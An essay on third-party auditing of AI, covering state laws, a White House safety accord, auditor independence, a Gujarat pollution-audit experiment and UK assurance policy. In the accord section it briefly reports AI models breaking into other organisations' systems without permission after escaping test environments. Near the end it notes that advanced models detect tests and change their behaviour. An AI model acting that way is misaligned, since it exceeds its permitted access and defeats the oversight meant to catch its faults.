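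Verifiers have a reason to keep their lists of harms short. The department can remove a verifier if a model the verifier approved causes a harm it claimed to prevent, and that harm exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Harms left off the list don't count for this purpose, although the department can also remove a verifier in the public interest.

A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will develop criteria for evaluating the pilot. It may consider how many companies took part, how the pilot affected innovation, and whether verifiers met their targets for reducing harm. A strict verifier that no developer chose would look like a failure if judged by participation.

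### Three other states

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills.

| State | Who decides which harms matter | What the legislation makes compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Each verifier, with the state's approval | Nothing for developers |
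| Illinois | Legislators, who chose catastrophic risk | An annual outside audit of frontier developers |
| California | Working groups that a state agency will convene | Registration for anyone who offers AI audits |
| Virginia | Undecided | A study of how to license auditors |

Illinois is the only one of the four states that requires "frontier" developers, those that build the most capable AI models, to hire an auditor, so they can't drop the audit if it becomes expensive. Its law also has the narrowest scope. It covers catastrophic risks and the security and management practices used to contain them, so a developer could do well in its audit even if its model unfairly rejected job applicants.

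Each developer in Illinois also writes and publishes its own framework for handling those risks. Legislators chose the risks, but the developer keeps much of the control over the threshold, similar to a company under ISO/IEC 42001. Publication should make a weak framework easier to criticise.

California has put off deciding which harms audits should measure, and its registry deals only with who may audit. If the state's working groups consist mainly of developers and audit firms, the standards may look like AIUC-1, whose advisers were mostly security leaders from large companies. Unions and civil rights groups could argue for adding harms to workers and applicants, as unions and indigenous groups did at FSC, but only if the agency invites them.

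### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and a committee of independent board members oversees all of this work.

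The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and its "alignment", roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. The two-page accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. It also commits companies to ensuring that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

Most of the people these commitments would protect are outsiders. Business customers didn't need to ask for them, and recent incidents probably explain the hacking commitment better than customer demand does. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing. The promise to check for this harm came after the harm was visible, as happened with the video of dolphins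 in tuna nets.

The accord's list of risks does not include harms to job applicants, to people whose data a model reveals, or to children who become attached to chatbots. The listed risks are only examples, so a company could ask its auditor to examine any of these harms, but it has not promised to.

The companies later agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the controls by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. They must have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

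Each company will choose its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably use. An auditor hired early could point out missing subjects, but it would then be judging controls it had helped design. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

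Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms similarly. The signatories accepted, however, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Matus listed persuading politicians that regulation is unnecessary among the reasons firms join voluntary schemes, and that would be a good reason to sign this accord. If that was their main reason, the companies have the strongest incentive to check for the harms that worry politicians.

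### What the auditors object to

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which audits companies against AIUC-1 and sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Still, she gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design, which is an obvious problem.

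Her remarks on scope matter more to which harms get measured. She describes an evaluator that agrees to examine a small part of a developer's safety work and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She wants reports to state clearly what the evaluator examined and what it left out.

This would help a bank that reads the report before buying. It would do much less for somebody harmed by a risk outside the audit's scope. Desai asks for standards for assessors and reports, but not for a minimum list of harms.

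A-LIGN, another commercial audit firm, made a similar request in its commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would compete for this work, so they have more reason to want strict entry requirements than to insist on auditing subjects their clients would rather avoid.

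Shortly before the accord, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, one of the signatories, would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged the problem with funding its own evaluators and said that pooled or government funding would be better.

### What developers already ask outsiders to test

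Outside testing of frontier models began well before the accord. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's members, including several of the largest AI developers, use such testing.

Members begin with their own safety frameworks, which concentrate on severe harms such as substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer tests whether a new model has dangerous abilities above a set threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

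Outside assessors can check this work. If a model falls just short of the threshold for doing AI research by itself, an assessor might rerun the tests. A biologist might ask whether a set of questions on laboratory methods covers the steps that hold weapon makers back or only tests general knowledge. Other assessors use their own methods to attack the safeguards, and some supply expertise that the developer lacks.

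In these checks, the Forum wants reviewers to look for missing kinds of test and to notice when the tests assume a single level of user skill. But reviewers assess only how the developer measures harms already in its framework, so recommending that it also measure compulsive use of its chatbot would be outside their role.

The Forum says its report doesn't cover wider AI auditing, general tests of model performance or checks on legal compliance. Developers also choose when to bring in assessors and how much the assessors examine. Some of this is reasonable, because few organisations can do such work securely and repeating all the tests is expensive. A report about severe risks can also fairly stick to severe risks.

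Customer demand doesn't explain this list well, since few companies would pay extra for a model because an outsider had checked its knowledge of pathogens. The developers chose the subject themselves. Their reasons may include conviction, fear of regulation and the damage a disaster would do to their business. Those reasons also give them more cause to test for catastrophes than for the small, scattered losses of rejected job applicants.

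### A wider list

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, including errors that harm users or third parties;
- information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data;
- social effects that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

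This list explicitly includes third parties, so an auditor could examine Pennant's wrongful rejections as errors that harm them. The last category adds harms missing from both the accord and the Forum's examples.

The proposal also widens the scope to the whole company. A developer can do harm with a model it uses only internally, so auditors would examine internal use, security and how managers make safety decisions, as well as products on sale. They would need access to training processes, governance records and staff, and they could set their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

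Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The second level involves more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company's risks, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out the two highest levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top one.

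Some of the contributors work for organisations that could win business from such audits, including two at AIUC and others at the testing groups METR and Apollo Research. They may not all agree with the whole paper. The paper does propose rules that would constrain auditors, such as disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

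A developer still has to agree to the audit, and the wide scope makes agreeing more expensive. The paper suggests that governments could require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. Public buyers gave LEED a group of owners who couldn't easily leave when its rules became stricter, and they might do the same for AI audits if they specified what the audits had to cover.

Even a developer that accepted all four categories might not face a demanding test in each. The auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. For weapons, a developer usually has a detailed policy and a threshold that the auditor can use. If a developer has no claims or policy on addiction, the auditor has much less to check against, unless a law or written industry standard covers it.

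## Ways to pay for measuring harms that no customer asks about

Most of the auditors described so far work for the firm they audit. People who want AI audits to catch more harm often propose that someone else choose and pay the auditor, and one good experiment has tested that arrangement.

### Factories that couldn't choose their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order requires factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures a fixed list of pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $500. A proper audit of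 a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

The researchers worked with the pollution board to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, for two years.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
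| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Pay in the second year | No link to accuracy | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better firms.

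Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the largest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. It also didn't test whether independent payment would lead auditors to measure more kinds of harm, because they measured the same pollutants under both systems. The accuracy bonus depended on how closely an auditor's reading matched a second reading of the same pollutant, so an auditor who noticed an unfamiliar chemical in the drain would have earned nothing extra for reporting it.

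The factories also had no right to refuse an audit, and the board could close any that refused, although about 30% submitted no report in a typical year. A firm in a voluntary scheme can leave, as many of the orchards did over the wage rule. A central pool can pay for the measuring but not for the wages the rule requires.

A pool would still make it easier to lengthen the list. If the Gujarat board added a pollutant, it could raise the fee to cover the laboratory test, and no auditor could win business by skipping the test.

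### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards and decide which firm audits which developer. Companies could choose to pay a fee that would fund the system and help new audit firms enter the market.

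Like the Gujarat experiment, the proposal assigns auditors neutrally and pays them from pooled money. It would probably also need the experiment's surprise rechecks, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee has little reason to work hard if nobody repeats the tests.

The accreditation system's effect on the list of harms would depend on what its standards required. If every accredited auditor had to compare how a hiring agent treats different ethnic groups, Pennant couldn't find an accredited auditor willing to leave the comparison out. If the standards covered only auditors' skill and independence, the list would stay as short as it is now. Because the fee is opt-in, Pennant could also stay outside the system unless a law or an important customer required it to join.

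The Federation's memo argues that Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so agencies should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) supports this concern, reporting that the government's AI-testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure, and an administration that disliked audits for discrimination could drop them from the standards, as USDA withdrew the rule on hens.

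Government could also pay for the testing directly. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for compulsory vetting of the most powerful models and considers the testing centre's $15 million budget too small for it to assess them systematically. A bigger budget would let the centre test more models, but the government would still choose what to look for.

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* would instead have an independent non-profit run a shared fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor partly by their record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). That test suits people who look for dangerous answers better than people who study which job applicants get rejected.

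### Donors have priorities too

Some of the best-known AI evaluators rely on donors. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them in a way that depends on their findings. The Forum also asks companies to bring in several organisations to cover "a range of priority risk areas".

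In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions how independent the forum's members are. He argues that many belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given heavily to work on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. He also points to people who have moved between the evaluators, the donors and the AI companies. Bak-Coleman thinks claims that AI is about to destroy humanity are crank claims, so he was unlikely to view this network favorably, but his point about money doesn't depend on that opinion. An evaluator can meet every condition in the letter and still look mainly for the harms its donors care about.

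Donors' focus on catastrophes isn't necessarily bad for outsiders, who would make up most of the victims. Donors have filled a gap in measurement, but they leave another if hardly any of them care about people whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects.

### Who gets to write the list

In AI testing, the client often helps decide which harms to test for. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with clients to define what "good" means, because there are no clear standards. One client in the car industry worried that its AI system would distract drivers, so her company had to invent a test for that.

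That client asked about a harm that could kill pedestrians, so clients don't always ignore harms to outsiders. Car makers have good reason to ask, since crashes are visible and lead to lawsuits. Clients whose products cause less visible harms have less reason to ask.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, published eight factors for effective outside assessment of AI in September 2026. The accompanying article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of the New York hiring law, which seems too narrow to have changed what employers do.

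CDT also worries about who is making the proposals. It found that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would put outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. If the companies draft the list of harms to measure, they can allow serious scrutiny of pathogen risks and still leave out harms in hiring, lending and policing.

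Giving affected people a vote is the most direct remedy, and it worked for unions and indigenous groups at FSC. The AI assessment designed at Carnegie Mellon also consults affected people, but an interview gives them less power than the ability to block a decision.

These seats would be harder to fill in AI certification. Loggers have unions, but rejected job applicants don't know who else the same agent turned down, and many don't know that an agent was involved. Civil rights groups could speak for them on discrimination, but would be less obvious representatives for someone with an unusual career history whom the agent always ranks last. Voting members can also adopt rules that drive firms away, as when some companies gave up their FSC certificates over the intact-forest rule.

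### One buyer can pay for everybody's test

Public buyers can do more with software than with apples, because a software company pays for a test once for all its clients, while a wage rule costs every farm separately. Suppose it costs Pennant £40,000 a year to compare its agent's rejection rates between groups, and its 99 private clients would each pay £100 more for the comparison. That would bring in £9,900, so Pennant doesn't do it. Then a public hospital group offers a contract worth £50,000 a year in profit, but only if Pennant makes the comparison. Pennant now has reason to do it, and if it corrects a fault in the agent, applicants to the other 99 employers benefit as well.

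The benefit may not extend fully beyond the hospital. Nurses applying to a hospital differ from people applying to a warehouse, so a fair result for one group may not hold for the other. Pennant might also correct only the version it sells to the hospital. Finally, the hospital has to ask for the comparison by name, whereas the public bodies asked only for a LEED level.

### Britain's plan for an assurance market

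Britain has tried to build up the market as a whole. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for AI "assurance", its word for checking and reporting on whether AI systems deserve trust. According to the roadmap, the British market has more than 524 companies and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms account for a fairly small part of that market.

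DSIT expects the AI assurance market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to using AI. A 2024 market study for the UK government put the market's potential for 2035 at just over £6.53 billion, so neither forecast deserves much weight. The study also found that buyers of assurance didn't understand the risks of AI, which held down demand. Even a buyer who would suffer from a fault may therefore not know to ask about it.

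The roadmap describes four weaknesses:

- buyers can't tell how good an assurance service is;
- there aren't enough people with the right skills;
- assurance firms can't get the information they need about AI systems;
- the market needs new tools for more capable AI.

DSIT is probably right about all four, but they concern how well auditors do their work. An auditor with excellent skills and full access can still have a client who wants only security tested.

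The government also considered stricter ways to guarantee quality. According to Tech Monitor, it put off certifying the assurance process because that would be complex, slow and expensive, and decided that accrediting assurance firms wasn't yet viable. It chose to start with the individuals who do the work.

Later work has followed that choice. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the profession. Computer Weekly reports that it is led by BCS, the professional body for computing, and chaired by the technologist Emma McGuigan. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium plans to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurance firms need. An £11 million fund will support new methods, according to the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). Keir Starmer's government,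 which wrote the roadmap, has since left office.

techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* sees demand growing among investors, insurers and purchasing departments. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. The first two kinds of customer care about harms that cost money, as the AIUC example showed for insurers. Public purchasing departments have more freedom to ask about the rest.

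In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that Britain's AI Security Institute help write requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them. A government contract would give those firms steady work, and the certificate would help them win private clients. This would probably improve the checks on power stations and water companies. A security institute is less likely to require tests of how AI systems treat benefit claimants, so another department would have to add them.

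### Paying for good results

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper, makes the best case for leaving this to the market. It argues that companies can't earn more by behaving well because outsiders can't tell that they do, the same problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. It cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

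Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that publishing more information doesn't solve the problem, because a company that documents a weakness helps its rivals and opposing lawyers exploit it, while a competitor that discloses less avoids that risk. They therefore want independent certificates based on results in actual use, including evidence that the system does some good. They think this would avoid a drawback of compulsory minimum standards, which companies tend to treat as the most they have to do.

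Certifying results is better than certifying paperwork. An AI management certificate can show that Pennant wrote a policy on wrongful rejections, but a certificate based on results might require someone to trace a sample of rejected applicants and see how many could have done the job. The paper's definition of trustworthy AI also includes fair and beneficial outcomes for the people a system affects, not just its buyer.

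The argument works where buyers would pay for better conduct if they could recognise it. An employer would surely pay more for an agent that demonstrably finds better staff, and might also pay to avoid a scandal. But some employers could have perfect information about wrongful rejections and still not pay to prevent them, just as most apple buyers wouldn't pay enough for the wage rule. The venture capitalists' answers don't settle this, because they were about financial success, which isn't affected by a harm that never costs the company anything.

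If the certificate weighs evidence of benefit against harm, an agent that saves employers millions could pass while treating one group of applicants badly, much as a LEED building can make up for poor air with points for being near a station. A separate minimum for each harm would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which harms to include.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that measurement is also a problem, noting that advanced models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour, and that hardly anybody monitors AI systems after release. Certification by results would need much of that monitoring to be in place first.

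### What a long list costs

A compulsory list stops firms from leaving, but it burdens small companies more than large ones. A $200,000 audit would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales and 20% of the revenue of a company with $1 million. Large companies may even welcome the rule because it keeps small rivals out. CDT warns about such "regulatory moats".

Illinois spared smaller companies the cost of audits by exempting them. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), its audit law will apply from January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That makes sense for catastrophic risk if only rich companies can build the most capable models. It would work badly for hiring, because a company with $5 million in sales can reject as many people as a much larger one. A shared fund could charge by revenue,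 as FSC does, so that small firms were still audited but paid little for it. They would still have to pay to fix any problems the audit found.

Employers have also objected to compulsory audits. In a comment collected in NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, a 2024 US government report, the HR Policy Association opposed requiring outside audits in employment for now. Its members, personnel executives at large companies, would have to commission the audits. The research group GovAI asked for audits of the developers of the underlying models, which would move most of the cost away from employers.

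The warning that longer lists lead to box-ticking is harder to dismiss. An auditor with 100 hours and 50 items can spend two hours on each. If the list doubles but the hours don't, each item gets one hour, and the easiest thing to check is whether a written policy exists. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* uses Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu's term "audit-washing" for audits whose criteria are so weak that the audits misrepresent the system. A long list of weak criteria may be worse than a short one, because people assume that somebody has dealt with every harm on it.

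Measuring a harm doesn't automatically reduce it. Miranda Bogen of CDT, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools". Evidence from Gujarat supports her claim, since the factories that cut pollution most were the ones the board was most likely to punish.

### Harms without a test

All of these remedies work best when somebody can say what to measure, and for some harms nobody can yet. Chowdhury wonders whether people who rely on AI to think for them gradually lose the ability to think critically. A test before release can't detect such a loss, because it might take years and would be hard to separate from other changes over that time. Fathom also puts subtle patterns of unfairness among the hardest things to measure.

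A bonus for accurate audits, like the one in Gujarat, would not help with these harms because there is no correct reading to check the auditor's against. Public buyers also can't write these harms into contracts, and certifiers can't set a pass mark for them.

Measuring harms that no customer asks about takes exploratory work. CDT (2025) places assessments on a scale from "specific", which asks a narrow question about a system, to "exploratory", which looks broadly for possible harms, including ones not yet known. Exploratory work might involve interviewing people who use a system, or reading a few thousand of its decisions to see what looks wrong. It doesn't produce a certificate, so an applicant who wants a label has little reason to buy it.

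Part of every audit fee, perhaps a tenth, could go into a shared fund that pays auditors to investigate whatever seems odd, even if no customer has asked about it. Observers on tuna boats are a modest precedent, since they ended up counting turtles and sharks too. Those observers could recognise a dead turtle, though, and an auditor may not recognise an unfamiliar harm in an AI system.
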